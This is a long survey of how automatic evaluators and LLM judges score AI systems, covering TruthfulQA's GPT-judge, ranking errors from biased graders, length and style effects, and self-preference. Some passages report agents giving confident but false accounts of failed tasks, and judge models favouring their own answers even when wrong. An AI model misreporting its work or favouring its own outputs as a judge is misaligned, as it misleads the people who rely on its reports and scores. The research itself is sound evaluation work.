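A few months after TruthfulQA appeared, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. When they tested it on TruthfulQA, they used GPT-judge only for the ordinary GPT-3 models, because it closely matched human grading on those. They used human evaluation for WebGPT because they considered its answers too different from those GPT-judge was trained on. Jacob Hilton worked on both papers, so the team knew GPT-judge's limits well.

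The best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. Comparing a human score with an automatic one is normally risky, since part of the difference may come from the graders. The risk here was probably small, at least for the largest GPT-3 model, because Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 the default and helpful prompts, and GPT-judge's scores had been within a point of the human scores on both. To suit a benchmark of short answers, the team cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (word fragments) and deleted any unfinished sentence. This accidentally left 74 answers, around 3%, empty, and they counted as truthful but uninformative.

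Lin and colleagues were similarly cautious. When they added results for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including WebGPT, they reported human scores for written answers. Other groups tested a wider range of model sizes with the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, which needs no grader.

GPT-judge still became a standard tool. Lin and colleagues had published its training data, and other teams used it to train their own copies. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, for example, describes fine-tuning a copy in 2023 through OpenAI's service with the default settings. "GPT-judge" was in effect a training procedure, which worked only as long as OpenAI provided the underlying model.

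### The end of the original model

GPT-judge was built on Curie, one of the older GPT-3 models that OpenAI announced in July 2023 it would retire, in *GPT-4 API general availability*. Anyone with a fine-tuned version of these models would have to train a replacement on a newer model. According to OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, Curie shut down on 4 January 2024, along with everything that customers had fine-tuned through the original service. After that, nobody could use the original GPT-judge to score new systems or to check published scores.

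OpenAI recommended the model davinci-002 as the replacement for Curie. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) retrained the judge on it for *Adaptive Activation Steering*, which presents a way to make a model more truthful by altering its internal activations while it writes. They warned that the change of judge model made their scores differ from those in earlier work. They also had ten experts evaluate the answers, a rare check on a rebuilt GPT-judge.

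The judge and the experts ranked the four systems in the same order, but their scores differed on how much the method helped. For the original LLaMA model, the method raised the judge's score from 24.0% to 58.0%, a gain of 34 points, and the experts' score from 23.4% to 47.9%, a gain of 24.5. For the chat version of Llama 2, the judge understated the gain, at 11.5 points compared with the experts' 14. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the judge favored any particular method, which is consistent with the two errors being in opposite directions. But the judge's score for LLaMA with the method was ten points above the experts', an error twice as large as any that Lin and colleagues had found.

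In February 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released replacements for GPT-judge and GPT-info that no company could withdraw, because both were built on Llama 2 7B, a model that anyone can download and keep. According to its description, *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B* is recommended only for grading new models on the existing questions and may fail on new ones. The description links to validation results but states no accuracy. A later pair built on Llama 3 8B has reported accuracies of about 93% for truthfulness and 94% for informativeness. These look as good as GPT-judge's, but the comparison means little unless the later pair was also tested on whole families of models left out of its training data.

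### How researchers grade TruthfulQA answers now

Many teams now prompt a general model instead of training a special classifier. *LoFiT* (2024) gave GPT-4 the reference answers and asked it to judge each response true or false, and *TruthFlow* (2025) did much the same. These judges have the reference answers in their prompt, whereas GPT-judge had to learn them during training. References are less useful for judging informativeness, because "I have no comment" is listed as a correct answer to many questions. For that task, both teams therefore gave GPT-4 some human-graded examples.

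The method was still in use in 2026. In *Listen to the Layers*, published that year, the judge compares the meaning of each answer with lists of correct and incorrect ones. Changing the judge may not change which system ranks first. In *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025), two LLM judges ranked the methods almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.96. The ranking is therefore less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one judge, though the correlation doesn't measure agreement with people.

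The models behind prompted judges can also be withdrawn. OpenAI scheduled the version of GPT-4 used in *LoFiT* for shutdown in March 2026, and davinci-002 for September 2026.

Other researchers use multiple choice, which needs no judge. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) uses a version called MC1, which takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. *TriEval* (2026) asks for a single letter and uses only the first 60 questions. These scores are easy to reproduce, but they measure whether a model can recognise a true answer, not whether it writes one.

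The older multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA also had a flaw. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warned in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that a model might pick the odd one out without knowing the answer, which could inflate its score. They released, and now recommend, a version with two options per question. They chose each wrong option by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the right one in format and length.

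Differences in style between true and false answers remain a concern. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes typical true answers in TruthfulQA as more likely to contain negation and hedging, while typical false ones are plain positive statements. To separate truth from style, the study uses pairs of answers with the styles swapped, and keeps a pair only if GPT-5.4 judges that the true answer is still true and the false one still false. GPT-judge was trained on thousands of the original reference answers, so it could have learned to use the same cues. However, it tended to reject true answers that were carefully qualified, which suggests that it had not simply learned to treat hedging as a sign of truth.

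## Can an evaluator that errs on single answers still rank systems correctly?

An evaluator that errs on single answers can still rank systems correctly, as long as its mistakes affect all the systems about equally. GPT-judge, for example, misjudged roughly one answer in ten but ranked systems almost as people did. Its ranking differed from theirs mainly because it overrated two systems.

### The observed pass rate

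Suppose an evaluator passes or fails each answer. A system's true rate is the share of its answers that deserve to pass. The evaluator's hit rate is the share of these good answers that it passes, and its false-pass rate is the share of bad answers that it passes by mistake. Adding the two kinds of pass gives the system's score:

observed pass rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

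Say that system A has a true rate of 60% and system B one of 55%, and that the evaluator has a hit rate of 95% and a false-pass rate of 10% on both. Then

A: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61.0%

B: 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 56.75%

Both scores are slightly too high, and the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 4.25, but A is still ahead. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed pass rate = false-pass rate + true rate × (hit rate − false-pass rate)

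If the two error rates are the same for both systems, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the hit rate minus the false-pass rate, here 0.85. An evaluator that passes good answers more often than bad ones will therefore put the better system first, given enough answers.

Even a poor evaluator meets that condition. One with a hit rate of 70% and a false-pass rate of 40% judges only about 66% of the answers correctly, but it still scores A above B, at 58% to 56.5%. However, the gap is now only 1.5 points, and distinguishing it from chance takes about eight times as many answers as it would for a gap of 4.25 points.

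### How unequal errors reverse the order

Now suppose the first evaluator wrongly passes B's bad answers more often than A's, with a false-pass rate of 25% on B and still 10% on A. B's score becomes 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 63.5%, which puts it 2.5 points ahead of A, even though the evaluator still judges 86% of B's answers correctly.

| Evaluator | Correct verdicts, both systems | Score for A (true rate 60%) | Score for B (true rate 55%) | Order |
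|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, same errors on both | 93% | 61.0% | 56.75% | Correct |
| Poor, same errors on both | 66% | 58.0% | 56.5% | Correct |
| Good, but passes more of B's bad answers | 89.5% | 61.0% | 63.5% | Reversed |

A developer who chose between these evaluators by their agreement with people would prefer the third to the second and then pick the wrong system. Testing more answers would only increase the statistical certainty of B's false lead.

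The order can reverse even when the false-pass rates differ by less than 15 points. In this example, a false-pass rate on B above about 19.4% is enough. If B's true rate were 59%, one point below A's, a rise in its false-pass rate from 10% to just over 12% would be enough. Close comparisons are therefore the most vulnerable to differential bias.

Differences this large do occur. If the accuracies and scores Lin and colleagues published come from the same held-out judges, GPT-judge labelled as true about 2.5% of the false answers GPT-3 gave with its default prompt, but about 19% of those it gave with the long-form prompt. An evaluator's error rates can change with factors such as the length or style of the answers, so rates measured on one system may not hold for another. A developer who has human labels for some of each system's answers can estimate the rates separately and correct the scores.

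### More than two grades

When there are only two grades, a judge that treats all systems alike will rank them correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this is not guaranteed with three or more. Suppose answers are worth 0, 1 or 2 points. System A writes only mediocre answers worth 1 point, so its true average is 1. System B's answers are worth 2 points 45% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 0.9. A judge that grades the best and worst answers perfectly but gives half of the mediocre ones 0, whichever system wrote them, will score A at 0.5 and B at 0.9, because only A writes mediocre answers.

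Turning the grades into a pass rate doesn't fully solve this. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), which presents a translation system, reports the percentage of translations that an LLM judge scored at least 4 out of 5, because human results were not yet available. Each translation now either passes or fails, but the judge's hit rate depends on how far above the threshold the good translations are. A slightly harsh judge is more likely to fail a translation that deserves a 4 than one that deserves a 5. If one system's good translations are mostly 4s and another's are mostly 5s, the judge's hit rate will be lower on the first system, even though it applies the same standard to both.

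### Why a biased metric can beat a human evaluation

A human evaluation can also rank systems in the wrong order because of an unlucky sample. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes a case from the 2020 contest for translation metrics at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The first human evaluation disagreed with most of the metrics about which of two translation systems was better, but a second human evaluation supported the metrics.

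Wei and Jia argue that human ratings are unbiased but have high variance, while automatic metrics are biased but have low variance. Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B. A human evaluation is right on average, but with a standard error of 2 points it will put B ahead about 31% of the time. A metric that understates A's lead by half a point, with a standard error of a quarter of a point, will put B ahead only about 2% of the time. Low variance helps only when the bias is smaller than the difference between the systems. If the same metric understated A's lead by 1.5 points, it would put B ahead about 98% of the time.

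Wei and Jia studied how often this happens in practice, using translations into English from the WMT contests of 2016 to 2019. The data covered 1,324 pairs of systems, with at least 1,300 human judgments per system on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured pairwise error, the share of pairs that a metric and the human evaluation ranked in opposite orders. They then simulated repeat experiments by resampling the data 10,000 times, which let them split the error into three parts.

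Noise is the part of the error that arises because the human evaluation used as the answer key sometimes picks the wrong winner. Bias is the share of system pairs that the metric would get wrong even with an unlimited number of translations. Variance is the effect of the metric's choice changing between samples of translations. Noise and variance can also make a wrong choice appear right, so their figures are net effects.

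| Method | Pairwise error | Noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the human evaluation | 6.5% | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| BLEURT (2019 only) | 12.8% | 0.5 | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

The last three columns are in percentage points and don't always add up to the pairwise error because of rounding. Most of the metrics' error is bias, so a larger test set would barely improve them, but more judgments would steadily improve the human evaluation.

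BERTScore compares a translation with a reference using a language model's numerical representations of the words. It was not trained on human ratings, so it is not a learned evaluator in the same sense as BLEURT. Because BLEURT was trained on the WMT ratings from 2015 to 2018, Wei and Jia tested it only on the 2019 systems. The two metrics' errors come from different sets of pairs, so BERTScore's lower figure doesn't show that training on ratings does harm.

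Wei and Jia estimated that a human evaluation would need about 600 judgments per system to be as accurate, on average, as BERTScore with unlimited translations. Noisy raters are only part of the reason. Even an imaginary annotator who gave every translation its exact average human score would need about 300 judgments per system, they estimated, because the translations sampled from one system may happen to be better than its usual output.

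Small differences are much harder to detect. Wei and Jia calculate that when two systems differ by one point out of 100, even the perfect annotator needs at least 10,000 judgments to identify the better one with about 90% accuracy. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a three-point difference takes roughly a ninth as many. In the 2019 contest, fewer than three points separated the top five systems for translating Chinese into English.

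BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference in more than half of the pairs of systems where the human evaluation showed none. Wei and Jia count this as an advantage, and for developers who test many small changes it may be the only evidence they can afford. But a significance test accounts only for sampling variation, so it can't detect a metric's bias towards one of the systems.

### Summaries, and the assumption about human ratings

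The metrics did far worse on summaries. Wei and Jia used a dataset of 17 summarisation systems with 100 summaries from each, rated by three experts. The pairwise errors of five metrics ranged from 29.6% for ROUGE to 39.0% for SUPERT, which works without reference summaries. Guessing would give 50%, and repeating the human evaluation gave 6.7%. Nearly all of the metrics' error was bias, so the break-even point for translation doesn't apply to summaries.

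Wei and Jia's argument also assumes that human ratings are unbiased. They define a system's true quality as the average of an unlimited number of ratings from the same kind of rater, so any mistake those raters share is built into the true quality. The WMT ratings came from crowdworkers and researchers, who are less sensitive to some errors than professional linguists. Wei and Jia mention a study in which metrics agreed with professional linguists more closely than crowdworkers did. Some of what they count as metric bias may therefore be bias in the ratings.

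Human rankings of systems also depend on what raters are asked to judge. In one earlier WMT contest, people rated translations separately for grammar and for meaning, and the two sets of ratings produced different rankings. Which system is better therefore depends on what someone wants from a translation.

### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

The more recent WMT contests show how far apart the two levels can be. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic evaluators with human ratings of about 20 translation systems per language pair. Twelve of them were general language models with a simple grading prompt. These are some of the results for the 14 language pairs with reference translations:

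| Evaluator | How it works | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Counts shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained on human ratings, but sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The third column is soft pairwise accuracy, which compares an evaluator's confidence that one system is better than another with the confidence that the human ratings support. The share of system pairs that an evaluator ordered correctly is almost the same, at about 85% for GPT-4.1. The last column is the share of translation pairs that an evaluator ordered, or tied, as the human ratings did.

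GPT-4.1 scored highest at ranking systems and Claude 4 came close, but both were well behind chrF, a simple metric from 2015, on single translations. A developer who chose an evaluator only by its single-translation score would have rejected two of the best ones for comparing systems.

The figures in the last column are somewhat suspect, however, because Sentinel-cand scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 even though it never sees the source text and so can't tell whether a translation is faithful. The organisers include such evaluators to detect tests that reward misleading cues. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the older metrics did, and suggest that the unusually difficult and long texts, or the wider range of languages, may have contributed. The LLM judges may be better at assessing single translations than these figures indicate.

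COMET's result shows differential bias. Its score for ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770 when Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems whose developers might have tuned them to automatic metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking, which the human ranking would replace, might favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations.

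Lavie and colleagues also measured how large a difference in scores must be to predict a significant difference in human ratings. When GPT-4.1 scored two systems 1.5 points apart, there was an 80% chance that the difference was statistically significant by its own scores. For an 80% chance that human ratings would significantly favor the same system, the difference had to be 6.1 points. For COMET, too, the difference had to be about four times as large to predict the human result as to reach significance by its own scores. So when two systems are similar, a significant result from an evaluator is much weaker evidence than it looks.

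WMT (2026) repeated the contest with 21 language pairs, eight of them marked as priorities. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results for those eight. Gemini 3.6 Flash, used as an LLM judge, scored 0.924 for ranking systems, compared with 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET. On single translations it scored 0.736, compared with 0.601 for chrF and 0.610 for COMET, so the LLM judge now led at both levels. The organisers had changed the measure for single translations to a correlation, so these single-translation scores can't be compared with those from 2025. At ranking systems, chrF came strikingly close to the LLM judge, even though it does not take meaning into account.

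### LLM judges as rankers of chatbots

Chatbots are harder to rank than translation systems in one respect, because people want different things from them. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024) tested 48 judges on 63 chatbots' answers to the same 500 requests. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 came from prompting ten language models in four ways, such as asking for a score out of 100 or for a comparison with a fixed answer. The study compared each judge's ranking of the chatbots with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

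The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B using a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", had a tau of 0.83, so it reversed about one pair in twelve. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, as did GPT-4o. The method of asking for judgements mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and judges that did better on RewardBench did not always rank systems better.

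Several judges exaggerated the differences between chatbots. Where the stronger chatbot won about 80% of human votes, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. In the pass-rate formula, by contrast, the gap shrinks. Differences in taste among the voters may have pulled the human results towards an even split. The judges may also have relied on stylistic signs of a strong chatbot. Either way, a larger gap makes it easier to rank the systems from fewer answers, provided that the judge favors the right one.

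Gera and colleagues also measured how far each judge favored particular chatbots, after allowing for this exaggeration. Most of the judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges whose bias varied more from one chatbot to another tended to rank less accurately, with a correlation of −0.56. This correlation is partly built in, because both measures depend on the distance from the human results, but it is consistent with errors distorting a ranking when they differ between systems.

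The judges in this test never saw the answers that people voted on, because the requests came from a separate collection. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) instead had five current models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons with known human votes. The comparisons covered nine chatbots, and the models judged each one with the two answers in both orders. The human votes showed a statistically significant winner in 23 pairs of chatbots. The last column shows how many of those pairs also had a significant winner in the judge's verdicts, and how often it was the same chatbot.

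| Judge | Kappa on single votes | Kendall's tau | Significant results that matched the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Flash-Lite reversed only two of the 36 possible pairs of systems, even though its kappa of 0.30 would normally count as poor. The kappa is low partly because each comparison had just one human vote, and that voter may have had unusual taste. The sample also excluded comparisons that the human voter called a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement.

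Flash-Lite and Haiku also had the low variance that Wei and Jia describe. In 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to find the humans' winner at least 95% of the time. In eight of the pairs, it took 50 or more human votes to do the same. Of the other three judges, Sonnet failed to reach 95% in six pairs even with up to 100 verdicts, Opus in eight and Luna in 16.

The judges' unequal treatment of the chatbots explains much of this. Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Luna favored Anthropic's chatbots even more strongly, although it is an OpenAI model. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, and that setting may be the cause. Voters also chose the answers they liked, which were not necessarily correct. The larger Anthropic models may have matched the voters less well because they gave more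 weight to accuracy than to presentation, but Han and Kim did not test this.

How well a judge ranks systems can depend as much on the task as on the judge. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, automated judges' rankings of models typically correlated with those of human panels at no more than 0.35, and changing the judge often changed the ranking.

Even a high correlation may be weak evidence that an evaluator can make the comparisons developers care about most. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that researchers validate judges under conditions quite different from those of model development, and argue for testing them on systems of similar ability. A test set that ranges from small, old chatbots to the best available contains many easy pairs, which raise the correlation, but a developer comparing this week's version with last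 week's has to rank two systems that are hard to tell apart.

Without human labels, developers often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim found that this mainly helps to filter out a bad judge's errors. Luna's significant results were right only half the time, but when Haiku or Flash-Lite agreed with Luna, they were right in seven cases out of eight. However, only eight of the 23 pairs still had a result. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other didn't help, because both made the same single mistake. A developer who sees two judges agree can't tell which of these situations applies. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels to choose a judge for the task.

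## Which features of a text or task mislead evaluators?

An evaluator's score can depend on features unrelated to quality, such as a text's length, its layout, a confident tone or which model wrote it. These features cause differential bias when they are more common in some generators' texts than in others'. For example, an evaluator that overrates long answers favors a wordy generator over a concise one. A separate problem is that on some tasks the evaluator can't determine what a good answer would be.

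### Length

Padding fooled some early LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

GPT-4 could recognise blatant repetition, but length still affected its judgements. In AlpacaEval, a 2023 benchmark, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with itself, changing only how much detail it was told to give. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

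To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. They used it to calculate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With the correction, the concise and verbose versions won 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also lower the win rate of answers that are better because they are longer.

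*Reliability without Validity* (Norman et al., 2026) found almost no length bias in its 21 judges. For pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict ranged from 0.0004 (MiniMax M2.7) to 0.0103 (GPT-4o-mini). Norman and colleagues contrast this with studies from 2023 that attributed 20–40% of the variance to such effects, which, taken literally, would mean a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.63. They warn that they tested only one grading prompt and one measure of length bias, so the problem may persist elsewhere.

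Another reason for caution is that these correlations are smaller than chance would normally make them. With 2,391 comparisons, a judge that ignored length would typically have a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. All 21 judges were at about half that or less. This could be a coincidence that affected all of them, since they judged the same answers. But people tend to prefer longer answers when the extra length makes them more complete, and judges that agree with people about 80% of the time would be expected to share some of that preference.

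The cause might be a mistake in the calculation, though this is only a guess. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if the calculation swapped the answers but not their lengths, any preference for longer answers would almost cancel out. Length bias has probably fallen since 2023, but these figures are weak evidence of how much.

### Rewriting a text without changing its quality

A more direct test is to rewrite an answer and see whether the verdict changes. Dev and colleagues at RAND built the Judge Reliability Harness to do this. It uses a language model to paraphrase an answer, make it longer or shorter, or change its layout with blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. None of these changes should affect the score. The harness also submits unchanged copies, and for some benchmarks it rewrites answers so that the correct verdict is reversed.

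Dev and colleagues took about ten texts from each of three benchmarks and gave them to four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. For FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on responses to harmful requests. For PERSUADE, they scored school essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four.

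| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does, but the results for unchanged copies make this doubtful. On PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of the unchanged essays, so the low figures for layout may mostly reflect disagreement with the original scores. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disrupted the judges more than layout changes did. Only HarmBench clearly supports the conclusion, and with so few texts, a single one can change a judge's result by up to ten points.

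The effect of length was just as inconsistent. Compared with unchanged copies, longer versions lowered the match rate by 18 points on FORTRESS and raised it by 8.5 points on HarmBench. These rates also don't show whether the judges scored the longer versions too high or too low, so we can't tell from them which generators would benefit.

More worryingly, the judges gave the right verdict on only half of the reversed answers in FORTRESS, which is no better than chance. Some of the rewritten answers may have been faulty, although Gemini 3 Pro and a human reviewer had checked them.

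The PERSUADE results understate how accurate the judges are, because a judge gets no credit for giving an essay a 4 instead of a 5. In another test, the harness generated essays to fit each score. GPT-4o gave 77% of them the intended score and was off by 0.23 points on average.

The harness can also edit records of what an AI agent did, so that the agent breaks the rules in some and follows them in others. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported violations in 4 of the 16 records that had none. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each made only three mistakes across the 32 records. Llama 4 Maverick was also the most accurate judge on FORTRESS and HarmBench and cost a small fraction of what the others did, so a more expensive judge isn't necessarily more robust.

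### Style and confident tone

Presentation also influences people's ratings, and evaluators trained on those ratings can learn the same preferences. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used a regression to estimate how length, headings, lists and bold type affected human votes on Chatbot Arena. Length mattered far more than the other three. When they adjusted for all four, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. An evaluator that reproduced the unadjusted votes perfectly would therefore favor some generators for their style.

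A confident tone can be especially misleading when an agent reports on its own work. A customer-service agent might confirm a booking politely and in detail even though it failed. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, compared judges' verdicts on such conversations with the final state of the database. A judge with a generic rubric passed 17.3% of the failures. A rubric the researchers developed from labelled examples reduced the rate to 11.5%.

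This is a third fewer errors, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many, and the whole difference comes from three conversations. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three conversations would still favour the same rubric by chance a quarter of the time. The same small model acted as both agent and judge, so the tone may not be the only cause of the errors. The study still shows why the final state of the database is better evidence than the agent's account of it.

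A cautious tone can also lower a generator's score. GPT-judge, for example, tends to reject carefully qualified answers, which would put a cautious generator at a disadvantage.

### An evaluator's preference for its own text

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

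A judge model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes favouritism hard to detect. Suppose a judge prefers its own answers to a competitor's in 70% of comparisons. If people also prefer them 70% of the time, there is no sign of favouritism. If people prefer them only 55% of the time, the judge overrates them by 15 points, but this could still be because it prefers long answers and its own happen to be long. If a judge from another company also chooses those answers 70% of the time, the likely cause is a preference that both judges share.

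The relationship between the models can't fully explain why Han and Kim's Opus and Sonnet judges overrated Claude Opus 4, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna preferred Anthropic's chatbots even more strongly.

It is easier to tell whether an evaluator's preference for its own answer is justified when questions have checkable answers, because the preference is justified if its answer is right and the other is wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were more often correct. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this error.

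These biases may depend partly on whether a model can recognise its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to identify their own summaries better, and found that the models also came to prefer those summaries more strongly. If recognition is the cause, removing the generator's name from a text won't prevent favouritism.

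Dev and colleagues list self-preference among the known problems of LLM judges, but none of the harness's tests measures it. To check for it, a developer needs answers from several generators, along with human verdicts or known correct answers.

### Unfamiliar formats and visible verdicts

Most research on LLM judges concerns ordinary prose, and a judge that does well on prose may fail on structured data. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, tested judges on entity alignment, which means deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. A separate system had already labelled each pair "match" or "non-match". The judge saw the entries and their label and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported the label.

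The probability that a judge scored a correct label above an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, depending on the judge, the data and the prompt. Guessing would give 0.5, so in the worst case incorrect labels usually got the higher score. But when the same models had to decide whether the entries matched without seeing a label, they separated matches from non-matches with a probability of 0.93 to 0.95 on medical databases, and almost perfectly on some others. These results somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the non-matching entries were random pairs, which are usually easy to tell apart.

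Ravideshik and Kejriwal also reversed the labels and left everything else unchanged. The score moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, and stronger models reacted more. A good judge should react to some of these reversals, since reversing a correct label makes it wrong. The scores moved in both directions, so the reversals alone don't prove that the judges were endorsing whatever label they saw.

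One of their examples shows a different kind of mistake. The system had correctly labelled the entries for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the whole film series as a "non-match", but the judge gave this label only 3 out of 10. Without the label, the model also classified the entries as a match, with a confidence of 8 out of 10. The mistake came from confusing the film with the series, not from seeing the label.

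When seeing an answer misleads a judge, having the judge solve the problem first can help, as it did for GPT-4 on mathematics questions.

### When the judge doesn't know what is good

Judging gets harder when there is no answer to work out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a model's preference for its own text over another model's could not affect the results.

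Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

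The 19 models they tested scored between 41% and 60%, with an average of about 52%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, but this is weak evidence of skill. If 19 people flipped a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the luckiest would typically get close to 60%. Better evidence is that Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning, and rose by a similar amount when it scored each proposal separately.

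The gap remains with newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test with three of them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two were close to chance.

Each proposal was a response to a question. Part of the problem was that the models often judged proposals by how well they answered it, although the instructions told judges not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on this criterion. Five leading models averaged 29% accuracy on these pairs when they saw the question and 47% when they didn't. Hiding the question seems to have removed a bias, but their accuracy was still only about that of guessing.

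The models may also have detected relevant qualities but given them little weight. When Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal was more novel, the answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but little or no positive correlation with the models' own preferences. The models mostly preferred the proposal they rated as more important, and their judgements of importance were poor predictors of the researchers' preferences. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what makes research worthwhile. Showing the models examples of the researchers' verdicts helped only some of them.

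A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. With more time they might have changed some verdicts, so a low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean a model would choose worse research projects.

Automated graders have come much closer to experts on other professional work. GDPval's grader came within five points of the experts' agreement with each other. On *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-4.1 checks responses against criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response tells someone to seek emergency care. When OpenAI compared these judgments with physicians' own, GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician on five of the benchmark's seven themes. GPT-4.1 only had to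 check whether a response contained what physicians had already decided it should, which made grading easier even though medicine is no easier a subject than AI safety.

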